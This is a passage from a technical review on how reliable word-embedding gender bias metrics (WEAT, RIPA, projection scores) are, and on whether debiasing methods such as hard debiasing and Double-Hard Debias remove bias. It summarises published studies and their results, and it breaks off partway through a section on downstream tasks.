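The RIPA score for "surgeon" in the Google News vectors leans male when the base pair is "she" and "he", but female when it is "woman" and "man". In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions with each of Bolukbasi's ten base pairs separately to find out how common such reversals are.

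They compared four metrics. With only one pair of gendered words, Bolukbasi's projection and Caliskan's association score always agree on which gender a word leans toward, so the two count as one here. Unlike them, RIPA doesn't scale the word vectors. The fourth metric takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours among about 26,000 supposedly neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female. It doesn't use the word's own projection.

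Zhang and colleagues treated each base pair as a judge who calls every profession female or male, and measured the judges' agreement with kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of professions on which two judges agree, averaged over all pairs of judges, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each base pair called half the professions female, chance agreement would be 50%, and the reported kappas would translate as follows:

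| Metric | Kappa | Professions on which two base pairs agree | Changes of base pair that shift the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and association score | 0.45 | about 73% | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | about 71% | 66% |
| Neighbour metric | 0.29 | about 65% | 71% |

The standard deviation in the last column is calculated from the scores of 48,088 common words. Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction of bias with all ten pairs when measured by the projection or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did when measured by the neighbour metric.

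Reversals are so common because the difference vectors of the ten base pairs point in substantially different directions. Their average cosine with one another is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That cosine is still very high for this embedding, where differences between random words average 0. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, scoring them on two difference vectors 60 degrees apart would assign opposite genders to one word in three. The professions reverse slightly less often than that.

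The choice of word pair matters more than the choice between similar formulas. With the same pair, RIPA and the projection agree closely (kappa 0.83). Replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" reversed the direction of the RIPA score for 91 of the 320 professions, although Ethayarajh and colleagues expected this swap to change RIPA little.

The scores also depend on a word's form, because "professor", "professors", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR" are separate entries with separate vectors. Their scores vary in size and direction from one base pair to the next, and the four forms don't all change in the same way. When projected onto the she–he line, "surgeon" falls on the male side and "surgeons" on the female side. Across 230 professions, the average kappa was 0.46 between a word and its plural, and 0.29 between a word and its all-capitals form. Capitalising the base pair can have an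 even larger effect. The directions from "gal" and "guy" hardly agreed with those from "Gal" and "Guy" (0.03), perhaps because the capitalised forms are also first names.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the projection on words whose gender is known. For 13 pairs of animal names, such as "lioness" and "lion", its average kappa with the right answers was 0.42, or about 71% correct. For 58 words derived from a 1974 inventory of feminine and masculine traits, such as "compassionate" and "assertive", the average was 0.17. The she–he pair scored above average on both lists, at 0.54 and 0.35. The animal test is difficult because "lion", "duck" and "dog" usually refer to animals of either sex.

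Little can be concluded from the direction of one profession on one line, given these results. They cast less doubt on comparisons between professions, because kappa depends only on which side of zero each word falls. A base pair that moved every profession towards the female side by the same amount would reverse many directions without changing the order of the professions.

### Where the word lists come from

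Averaging over a list of words reduces the influence of any one of them, but researchers still have to choose the list. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers took words from the text under study, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Other sources included the researchers' own judgment, dictionaries, crowd workers and official statistics. Some papers did not explain how the words were chosen.

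Several word lists build in the association they are supposed to test. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it will lean female however the text describes housework. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Caliskan's unpleasant words include "cancer", which in some texts may occur more often near one group's names for medical reasons. The surname lists meant to represent Black and White Americans both contain "Harris" and "Robinson", so the two lists barely differ in an embedding.

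Antoniak and Mimno tested whether the choice of words can change a conclusion, using the example question of whether reviews of romance novels describe women more negatively than reviews of history and biography do. For each genre, they measured how close six published lists of female words lie to the average of Caliskan's unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but widely different ones for history and biography, so the answer depends on which list is used.

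Another weakness of Bolukbasi's method is that it needs matched pairs. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the ten original pairs produced one dominant component. When Antoniak and Mimno kept the same 20 words but paired them at random, no single component dominated. A mismatched pair such as "she" and "son" differs in more than gender, and the other differences also influence the principal component. Caliskan's association score avoids this problem because it doesn't use pairs.

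Antoniak and Mimno didn't publish their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the published description. They reproduced most results, including the large differences between published lists of female words. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that pairs of lists with similar meanings give a less clear direction, but this did not generalise to the book reviews, where the tendency was absent or slightly reversed.

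Caliskan's permutation test doesn't account for the choice of word list. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, add that WEAT discards information before the test begins, because it averages each target word's cosines and treats the average as a raw observation. A word with cosines of 0.40 and 0.00 to two attribute words counts the same as one with 0.21 and 0.19, although the first average is much less certain.

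Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated data with no bias and easily obtained scores similar to published ones. Short word lists make this more likely. The formula linking WEAT's effect size to its p-value implies that two sets of eight words with no real difference would reach an effect size of 0.8 or more, in either direction, about one time in nine. With 25 words per set, this would happen about one time in 200.

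### Common words lean male

The theoretical argument about vector length gives reason to expect WEAT to be sensitive to word frequency. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, measured this effect by using Caliskan's 16 gendered words to compute an association score for every word in an embedding. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most common words leaned clearly male, while less common words leaned slightly female.

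This difference could come from the text itself, since common words might really appear more often in passages about men. To test this, Valentini and colleagues trained new vectors on the English Wikipedia and then on five copies of it with every word moved to a random position. Shuffling preserves each word's count but destroys its contexts, so "battle" and "beauty" no longer have characteristic neighbours. If common and rare words still differ in gender bias after shuffling, the difference can only come from frequency.

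The pattern persisted, with words that occur more than about 10,000 times leaning strongly male in both GloVe and skip-gram vectors. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram. Valentini and colleagues think the scores reflect how common the gendered words themselves are. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their copy of Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and embeddings tend to give common words similar vectors.

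The experiment shows that word frequency alone can produce the pattern. It doesn't show how much of the male lean in ordinary text comes from frequency, because shuffling the text removes almost all the other information that the vectors could capture.

In a follow-up, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) did the reverse, changing one word's frequency but not its contexts. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences were left, while "she" stayed above three million. Because the deletions were random, "he" kept the same kinds of neighbouring words. Yet when "he" became rare enough, common words in GloVe moved towards "she", now the more common pronoun, and rare words moved towards "he". GloVe then placed "war" and "battle" further towards "she" than "hostess",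 and "lioness" further towards "he" than "wrestler". In skip-gram, the deletions affected mainly the most common words.

No natural English text contains "she" 300 times as often as "he", so the experiment shows how the distortion arises but not how large it usually is. The distortion matters most when a study compares common words with rare ones, or texts from periods with different ratios of "she" to "he". It largely cancels out in a WEAT when the words in the two target sets are about equally common.

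Word frequency also affects Bolukbasi's gender direction. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Double-Hard Debias*, 2020) duplicated sentences containing "boy" in a training text and retrained GloVe. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angles to the difference vectors of the other nine word pairs shifted noticeably.

### An alternative based on counts

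Valentini and colleagues recommend the count-based ratio from their earlier work, on a logarithmic scale. It equals the difference between two values of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word $x$, a set of female words $A$ and a set of male words $B$, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(x,A)}{P(x)\,P(A)}-\log\frac{P(x,B)}{P(x)\,P(B)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

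$P(x,A)$ is the probability of finding $x$ near any of the female words. The word's own frequency, $P(x)$, appears in both terms and cancels.

The PMI score did not clearly depend on word frequency in either the real or the shuffled Wikipedia text. It leaned slightly male at all frequencies, even in the shuffled text, where it should be zero. It is also noisy for rare words and counts only direct neighbours. If words for women appear near "physician" but never near "doctor", the PMI score for "doctor" will not reflect the connection, whereas an embedding could, because the two words have similar contexts.

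### Retraining on the same text

Training starts from random vectors, so two runs on identical text give different embeddings. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings for each combination of two methods (skip-gram and GloVe) and three texts (two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles). Within each combination, the runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Du, Fang and Nguyen scored words with 23 base pairs and three formulas (the projection, RIPA and the neighbour metric).

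The intraclass correlation measures how well the runs agreed by comparing the variation of interest with the total variation. A value of 1 means the seed made no difference. Most words and base pairs scored above 0.6, which counts as moderate or better. Rare words were generally less reliable. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 in the full vocabulary.

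For a single word, however, the variation of interest is between base pairs, so a high value means that changing the seed affects the score much less than changing the base pair does. This fits Zhang's finding that base pairs often give conflicting results, but it doesn't show that the word's score is precise in absolute terms.

Du and colleagues also found low agreement between the three formulas for most words, even though the formulas' scores correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92. Differences in scale could explain this, because they lower the intraclass correlation but not an ordinary correlation. In Zhang's data, scores from the neighbour metric spread about eight times as widely as projections. Two sets of scores with that difference in spread would have an intraclass correlation of only about 0.25 even if they ranked every word identically.

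Finally, they used Cronbach's alpha, a standard check on questionnaires, to test whether words meant to measure the same thing do so. Most of Caliskan's lists, and the 23 base pairs taken together, reached the usual threshold of 0.7. The mathematics list did well on a science forum, but its results were low and erratic on a history forum, where people presumably write less about mathematics.

The threshold is easier to reach with more items. With eight words, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only about 0.23 between them, and with 23 base pairs only about 0.09. A shift that affects all words equally also leaves alpha unchanged. The base pairs can therefore pass this test and still give opposite directions of bias for many professions, as Zhang and colleagues found.

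### Removing a few documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied how much each document in a training text contributes to a WEAT score. They trained GloVe on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles. With ten different seeds, Caliskan's test of science and arts gave an average effect size of 0.96 on Wikipedia (standard deviation 0.15) and 1.14 on the newspaper (standard deviation 0.12). A single run on the newspaper text could therefore give 0.9 or 1.3.

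Brunet and colleagues estimated how removing a document's co-occurrence counts would move the vectors of the test's words, because retraining the embedding once for every document would take far too long. To check the estimates, they removed the documents with the largest predicted effects and retrained. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variance in the actual changes.

| Training text | Documents removed | Change in the science and arts effect size |
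|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 10 (0.03%) | falls by 40% |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 100 (0.3%) | falls by 147%, so the sign reverses |
| *New York Times* | 1,000 (0.07%) | sign reverses |

The documents also affected word2vec vectors. Removing the 10,000 most influential newspaper articles, less than 1% of the total, reduced the effect size in those vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. It also moved the science and arts words along a gender axis in the expected direction, so removing a small share of the articles can change projection scores too.

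The effects of most of the influential articles are easy to understand. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association between science and men, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Many of the articles are about astronomy because "astronomy" is the rarest of the science words. The rarest of the female words is "hers". A few documents can change a rare word's vector considerably, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as any other.

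Ordinary variation in the training text affects the scores much less. Brunet and colleagues removed 36 sets of documents at random, and only two of the removals changed a score significantly, both in the smaller Wikipedia text. Reversing the result took a deliberate search through the whole archive. That reversal is a reason to be wary of manipulation and of rare words in short lists, but it isn't evidence that the original result was an accident.

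### The mathematics and arts result

In Caliskan's web-trained GloVe vectors, the test of mathematics and arts was significant but had the highest p-value of the ten tests. Wang and colleagues ran the three gender tests on GloVe vectors trained on the January 2017 English Wikipedia before trying to remove the vectors' bias.

| Test | GloVe, web pages (Caliskan) | GloVe, Wikipedia (Wang) | word2vec (Caliskan) | word2vec (Wang) |
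|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.82 |
| Science and arts | 1.24 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.57 |

With eight words per set, an effect size must reach about 0.82 to be significant. The Wikipedia result for mathematics is well below that (p = 0.14), and the one for science is just above it (p = 0.04).

The last two columns suggest that the scores for mathematics differ because of the chosen words, not the training text. Both teams appear to have used the Google News vectors, and they got the same score for careers, yet their scores for mathematics differ by 0.85. The same vectors can't give different scores for the same words. Wang and colleagues write that they used men's and women's names as the attribute words, whereas Caliskan and colleagues used words such as "he" and "woman" for the two tests of school subjects.

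The smaller effect on Wikipedia could come from the encyclopedia, the names or both, so it is not a clean failure to replicate. The random seed is an unlikely explanation, because the gap of 0.51 is three to four times the spread that Brunet and colleagues found between training runs for the science test. Whatever the cause, the association of mathematics with men depends on details that do not affect the association of careers with men.

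### Averages, intervals and repeated runs

Averaging several base pairs makes the gender direction depend less on which pairs are chosen. Suppose two researchers each average ten different pairs, and any two of the 20 difference vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.5, as is typical of Bolukbasi's pairs. The two average directions would have a cosine of 0.91, which puts them about 25 degrees apart, compared with 60 degrees for two single pairs. They would give opposite gender leanings to one word in seven instead of one in three. Averaging can't correct a fault that all the pairs share, such as male words being more common than female ones.

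Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where each word list came from, checking its words for frequency and hidden assumptions, and repeating the measurement with alternative lists. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak keep every individual cosine and fit a statistical model with separate estimates for each word and for the list as a whole. They also include control lists of neutral words. Their intervals were fairly wide, and stereotyped words differed less from neutral words about people than one would expect from single scores.

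Averaging the scores from several training runs divides the random error by the square root of the number of runs. For the newspaper text, where the standard deviation was 0.12, the average of ten runs has a margin of error of about 0.08, compared with 0.24 for one run. Antoniak and Mimno retrained 20 times for each text on random samples of its documents, which also shows whether a result depends on a few documents.

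A cheaper method estimates the uncertainty from a single GloVe run. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, observe that if one holds the neighbours' vectors and the bias terms fixed, finding the vector of word $i$ is a weighted regression. The uncertainty of the estimate is then

$$\Sigma_i=\sigma_i^2\left(\sum_{j:\,X_{ij}>0}f(X_{ij})\,\tilde w_j\tilde w_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

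where $\sigma_i^2$ measures how badly the vector reproduces the word's co-occurrence counts, and the other symbols are those of the GloVe formula. Each neighbour adds a term to the sum, and a larger sum has a smaller inverse, so common words get precise vectors and rare words imprecise ones. Drawing many random vectors from this distribution and recomputing WEAT each time gives an interval for the score.

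This interval reflects how little data there is on a word. An interval from resampling documents reflects how much the word depends on particular documents. A rare word that many documents use in the same way will look stable under resampling even though its vector rests on few observations, while a common word concentrated in a few documents will look unstable despite having plenty of data. Neither interval accounts for a poor choice of word list.

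These checks are hardest to apply to the Google News and web-trained GloVe vectors, the embeddings that made the subject famous. Each set comes from a single training run, and the new formula needs the co-occurrence counts as well as the vectors. Someone who has only the published vectors can vary the chosen words but can't measure how much the scores would change in a second run.

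## Does a low score show that gender bias has been removed?

A low score shows only that one metric no longer detects the bias. Hard debiasing, the method in the Bolukbasi paper, sets the gender projection of every gender-neutral word to zero. But in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a classifier on the debiased vectors that predicted with 89% accuracy whether a word had originally been biased toward male or female. Later debiasing methods also did well on some tests and badly on others.

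### How hard debiasing works

Hard debiasing has three steps. The first finds the gender direction $g$ from the ten base pairs. The second, neutralising, removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along $g$ and scales the rest back to length 1:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

In the two-dimensional example, "nurse" at (−0.28, 0.96) and "engineer" at (0.28, 0.96) both move to (0, 1).

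The third step, equalising, applies to pairs that should differ only in gender, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let $\mu$ be the average of the two vectors and $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$ the part of that average outside the gender direction. The two words then move to

$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

Suppose "female" is at (−0.6, 0.8) and "male" is at (−0.28, 0.96), so that both lie on the female side, as they do in the Google News vectors. Their average is (−0.44, 0.88), and $\nu$ is (0, 0.88). "Female" moves to (−0.475, 0.88) and "male" to (0.475, 0.88). A neutral word at (0, 1) now has a cosine of 0.88 with each.

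Equalising makes "babysit" as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". It also erases useful differences between the two words, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version that keeps more of the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

After these steps, a neutralised word has a cosine of exactly zero with $g$, so DirectBias over such words is zero. The difference between the two words in an equalised pair lies entirely along $g$, so every neutralised word is equally close to both. A neutralised word's association score is also zero if the attribute words all come from equalised pairs. These zeros confirm only that the program did the subtraction correctly.

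### The Bolukbasi team's own results

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated "she" and "he" analogies from the debiased vectors and asked crowd workers to judge them as before. They also ran standard tests of embedding quality:

| | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical pairs among the 150 best | 19% | 6% |
| Match with human similarity ratings, first benchmark | 62.3 | 62.4 |
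| Match with human similarity ratings, second benchmark | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Score on an analogy benchmark | 57.0 | 57.0 |

The number of gender-appropriate analogies stayed about the same, so debiasing did little damage to the vectors. But the fall in stereotypical pairs is weaker evidence that bias was removed than it seems. The generator scores a pair by how closely its difference vector lines up with the difference between "she" and "he". Once those two words are equalised, their difference lies along $g$, and the difference between any two neutralised words is at right angles to it. A pair such as "sewing" and "carpentry" then scores zero, however stereotyped the rest of their vectors may be. Any stereotypical pair that remains must include a word that the procedure didn't neutralise.

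The softball example is a better test because it compares neutral words with each other. After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" came in. "Bookkeeper" only fell from second to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the improvement promising but acknowledge they can't quantify it.

### Recovering the gender that debiasing was supposed to remove

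Gonen and Goldberg tested Bolukbasi's debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe designed to isolate gender during training. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced GN-GloVe, which adds two terms to GloVe's training formula. One separates words that are male by definition from words that are female by definition in the vector's last coordinate. The other penalises neutral words for any component along a gender direction in the remaining coordinates. A user can then drop the last coordinate.

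On Wikipedia text, the average size of occupations' projections on the he–she line was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in hard-debiased GloVe. By this measure, GN-GloVe removed about a third of the bias and hard debiasing about three quarters.

Gonen and Goldberg took each word's original lean from the vectors without debiasing, and left out words that are gendered by definition. They then ran four tests on the vectors before and after debiasing:

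- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity, without telling it about gender. Accuracy is the share of words that ended up with others of the same original lean.
- **Classification.** They took the 2,500 most female and 2,500 most male words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it predict the original lean of the other 4,000.
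- **Neighbours.** For each word, they calculated the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male, and correlated this with the word's own original lean.
- **Neighbours of occupations.** They repeated the calculation for the occupations on Bolukbasi's list.

| Test | word2vec | word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
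| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbours, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours of occupations, correlation | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. In the debiased vectors, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

They also repeated Caliskan's three gender tests, using first names instead of words like "girl" and "brother", which debiasing handles well. All three associations were still significant in both embeddings, although the one for science and arts was barely significant in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047). For careers and family in GN-GloVe, the p-value was the lowest possible with two sets of eight words.

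The clustering and classification figures don't measure how much prejudice is left. The most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", and the most male ones "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". A program could separate many of these by topic, with clothing and motherhood on one side and sport on the other, even if no writer held a stereotype. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) similarly objects that a word's stereotype is partly predictable from its ordinary meaning, so nobody knows how widely stereotyped words should scatter in a fair embedding.

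Gonen and Goldberg's narrower conclusion, that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, still holds despite this objection. People can still work out from a word's debiased vector which gender the word was associated with before debiasing.

### Why so much survives

Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a strong projection of −0.3 on $g$ and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. After neutralising, their cosine is

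$$\frac{0.5-(-0.3)(-0.3)}{\sqrt{1-0.3^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.3^2}}=\frac{0.41}{0.91}\approx 0.45$$

If two words have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and each has a projection of −0.08 on the gender direction, the average size Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations, removing those projections would lower the similarity only to 0.497. Words that leaned toward the same gender therefore stay close to each other in the embedding.

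For the same reason, a WEAT that uses names still shows an association after hard debiasing. Neutralising the career and family words removes only the part of their association with the names that lies along $g$. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips report that hard debiasing lowered the careers and family score only from 1.62 to 1.22 on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia.

They also removed the gender direction from every word, including the gendered ones. Their own test then checked whether occupations rank in the same order by closeness to the average male word as by closeness to the average female word. The correlation between the two orders rose from 0.798 to 0.996, which is almost perfect, but the WEAT score of the same vectors was still 1.23.

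Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tried to remove gender more thoroughly. They trained a linear classifier, which separates groups with flat boundaries, to distinguish 7,500 female-leaning GloVe words, 7,500 male-leaning ones and a neutral group. They removed the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%.

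Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) qualifies this, because removing a single well-chosen direction blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did. Which directions a method removes may therefore matter more than how many. A direction computed from ten pairs like "she" and "he" is not the one that best separates thousands of stereotyped words. Which method did better also depended on the test, since the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores than the single projection.

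### What the debiasing theorem guarantees

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that subtracting gender from the vectors can remove bias completely, under a narrow definition of bias. They choose a set of word pairs $(x,y)$ and, as in their criticism of WEAT, call a word unbiased if its co-occurrence table entries for $x$ and $y$ are equal in every pair.

Let $B$ contain every direction that one can build by combining the differences $x-y$. Removing from a word's vector everything that lies in $B$ gives a new vector $w_d$ at right angles to each difference. If the original vectors reproduce the table exactly and each word's second vector is $\lambda$ times its main one, then

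$$w_d\cdot(\tilde x-\tilde y)=\lambda\,w_d\cdot(x-y)=0$$

A table rebuilt from the debiased vectors therefore has the same entries for both words in each pair, as if the training text had been unbiased for these pairs.

Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues run it doesn't meet the conditions. They first scale all vectors to length 1, which discards information needed to rebuild the table. They also remove only the first principal component, but ten pairs can require removing up to ten directions.

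Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Debiasing with "man" and "woman" doesn't ensure neutrality between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the two pairs' difference vectors may not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't rebut Gonen and Goldberg's finding that words could still be clustered by gender, but they suggest it may arise because a handful of pairs can't erase "all vestiges of gender".

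More pairs would help, but the theorem only makes a word's entries for "he" and "she" equal. It doesn't cover the word's entries for other stereotyped words. George and colleagues give the example of "handsome" and "engineer". If writers use both words mostly for men, the two will often occur together, including in sentences with no pronoun.

They tested this by changing the training text itself. Counterfactual data substitution, an existing method, swaps explicitly gendered words in the text to break up stereotyped associations. George and colleagues trained GloVe ten times on the original text and ten times on the altered text. Besides Caliskan's tests, they ran versions with stereotyped adjectives, such as "tough" and "sentimental", in place of gendered words or names. These are the median effect sizes:

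| Words compared | Gender measured by | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, arts | gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| science, arts | gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 |
| career, home | first names | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| male and female professions | adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| mathematics, arts | adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| science, arts | adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 |

In the first two rows, the stereotype has reversed. The last two rows use the same school subjects and the same vectors, but the association is as strong as before. A method that George and colleagues designed for such indirect stereotypes lowered the last three scores only to 0.81, 1.14 and 1.15.

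### Does Double-Hard Debias do better?

Wang and colleagues attributed the weakness of hard debiasing to word frequency. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, first removes one of the main directions along which all word vectors vary, because some of these directions mostly reflect how common words are. It then applies hard debiasing.

"Double-Hard Debias" tested the candidate directions one at a time by dropping each one, debiasing the vectors, and clustering the 500 most female and 500 most male words. It chose the direction whose removal made the clusters least accurate at separating the female words from the male words. This was the second direction in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and the eighth in word2vec.

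| Vectors | Clustering accuracy, 500 words per gender | Careers and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 62.1% | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GloVe, Double-Hard | 55.5% | 1.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 99.3% | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| word2vec, hard-debiased | 74.3% | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
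| word2vec, Double-Hard | 52.3% | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.68 |

Double-Hard Debias scores far better than untreated GloVe on both WEAT and the clustering test, but ordinary hard debiasing accounts for nearly all of the improvement in WEAT. The extra step changed the three GloVe effect sizes by at most 0.02. It did bring clustering closer to chance, but Wang and colleagues had used the same clustering test to choose which direction to remove, so the lower score doesn't establish that they removed more gender information. Checking that would require a test that wasn't used to choose the direction.

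WEAT is such a test. After Double-Hard Debias, the clustering program could hardly separate the words in word2vec by gender, but the WEAT effect sizes were still 1.73 for careers and 1.51 for mathematics, both highly significant. Clustering can miss gender because the program looks for the most obvious split in the data, which may be something else.

The accuracies also depend on details of the procedure. Gonen and Goldberg got 92.5% for hard-debiased word2vec, while Wang and colleagues got 74.3%, possibly because they didn't scale the vectors to length 1. Different metrics can also give conflicting results. GN-GloVe's projections were a third smaller than GloVe's, but its score for mathematics and arts was more than twice as high.

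### Searching without a list of stereotypes

All these methods test for stereotypes that a researcher already had in mind. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that finds associations without a researcher specifying them first. It sorts first names into 12 groups by similarity and 30,000 common words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. In each category, it finds the three words most closely associated with each group of names.

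A search for the strongest of many associations always finds one, even if it is due to chance. To check for this, the program rotates the name vectors at random relative to the word vectors 10,000 times and repeats the search each time. An association counts only if it is stronger than nearly all of those from the rotated vectors, with a further correction for the number of associations tested.

The program found 235 significant associations in the original Google News vectors. When Swinger and colleagues ran it on Bolukbasi's debiased version, the names still formed groups that ranged from 99% to 5% female. A first name usually does indicate gender, so this alone doesn't mean the debiasing failed. More tellingly, the most gendered groups had far fewer significant associations than before. In the 12 categories with the strongest results, the two most male groups had none, whereas the original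 vectors had associated a group of mostly male names with "beer" and "fatherhood".

Some stereotypes remained after hard debiasing. The most female group of names was still associated with "registered nurse" and "homebound". Another group, in which about half of the people with those names are Black, was still associated with "aggravated robbery". This second result is expected because hard debiasing targets only gender.

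Hard debiasing therefore does more than lower the DirectBias score, because it also weakened associations between names and words that nobody had listed in advance. Swinger and colleagues argue that finding nothing in such a broad search is some evidence that an embedding has little bias. But their program can miss groups whose first names don't form a cluster, and it found no separate group for Asian Americans when it used first names.

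### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A low score has many more possible explanations than a high one. A large, significant WEAT score may result from word frequency or a poor choice of words, but the vectors do contain the difference it measures. A low score may mean that the bias is gone, but the bias may also lie outside the direction the metric measures or appear only with other words. The test may also be too small to detect it. In Wang's GloVe vectors, the mathematics and arts test fell short of significance even before any debiasing.

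A low score is evidence that bias has been removed only to the extent that the score could have come out high. Hard debiasing sets DirectBias to zero whether or not "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", so that zero is no evidence about the rest of the vector. WEAT with first names, a newly trained classifier and Swinger's search can detect gender associations that remain after hard debiasing, and all three found them.

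## Do the scores predict how language systems behave?

An embedding's score poorly predicts how a system built on it will behave, unless the score and the system's task involve the same words. Researchers who raised and lowered WEAT scores found that systems using the embeddings did not reliably change to match. Stereotypes that Caliskan and colleagues measured in GloVe also appear in BERT and in chat models, but this does not mean that an embedding score can predict what those models will do in a given situation.

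### Changing the embedding and testing the system

Intrinsic metrics measure bias in the vectors, and extrinsic metrics measure bias in a system's behaviour. Researchers working on debiasing embeddings largely assumed that lowering intrinsic bias would also lower extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier research that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models.

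They trained skip-gram and fastText vectors (fastText builds a word's vector partly from shorter strings of letters inside the word). They then made the embeddings more or less biased in two ways. First, they changed the training text. Removing stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", lowers the bias, and removing counter-stereotypical ones raises it. Second, they changed the finished vectors with a program called Attract-Repel, which can push "she" away from "housekeeper" and pull it towards "analyst", or the reverse. They avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves groups of similar words in place, so they expected it to change the WEAT score without changing how the system behaves.

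Each embedding then became the fixed input to a system for one of three tasks:

- Coreference resolution in English, which means working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, has sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each in one version that fits the job stereotype and one that contradicts it. A biased system does better on the first.
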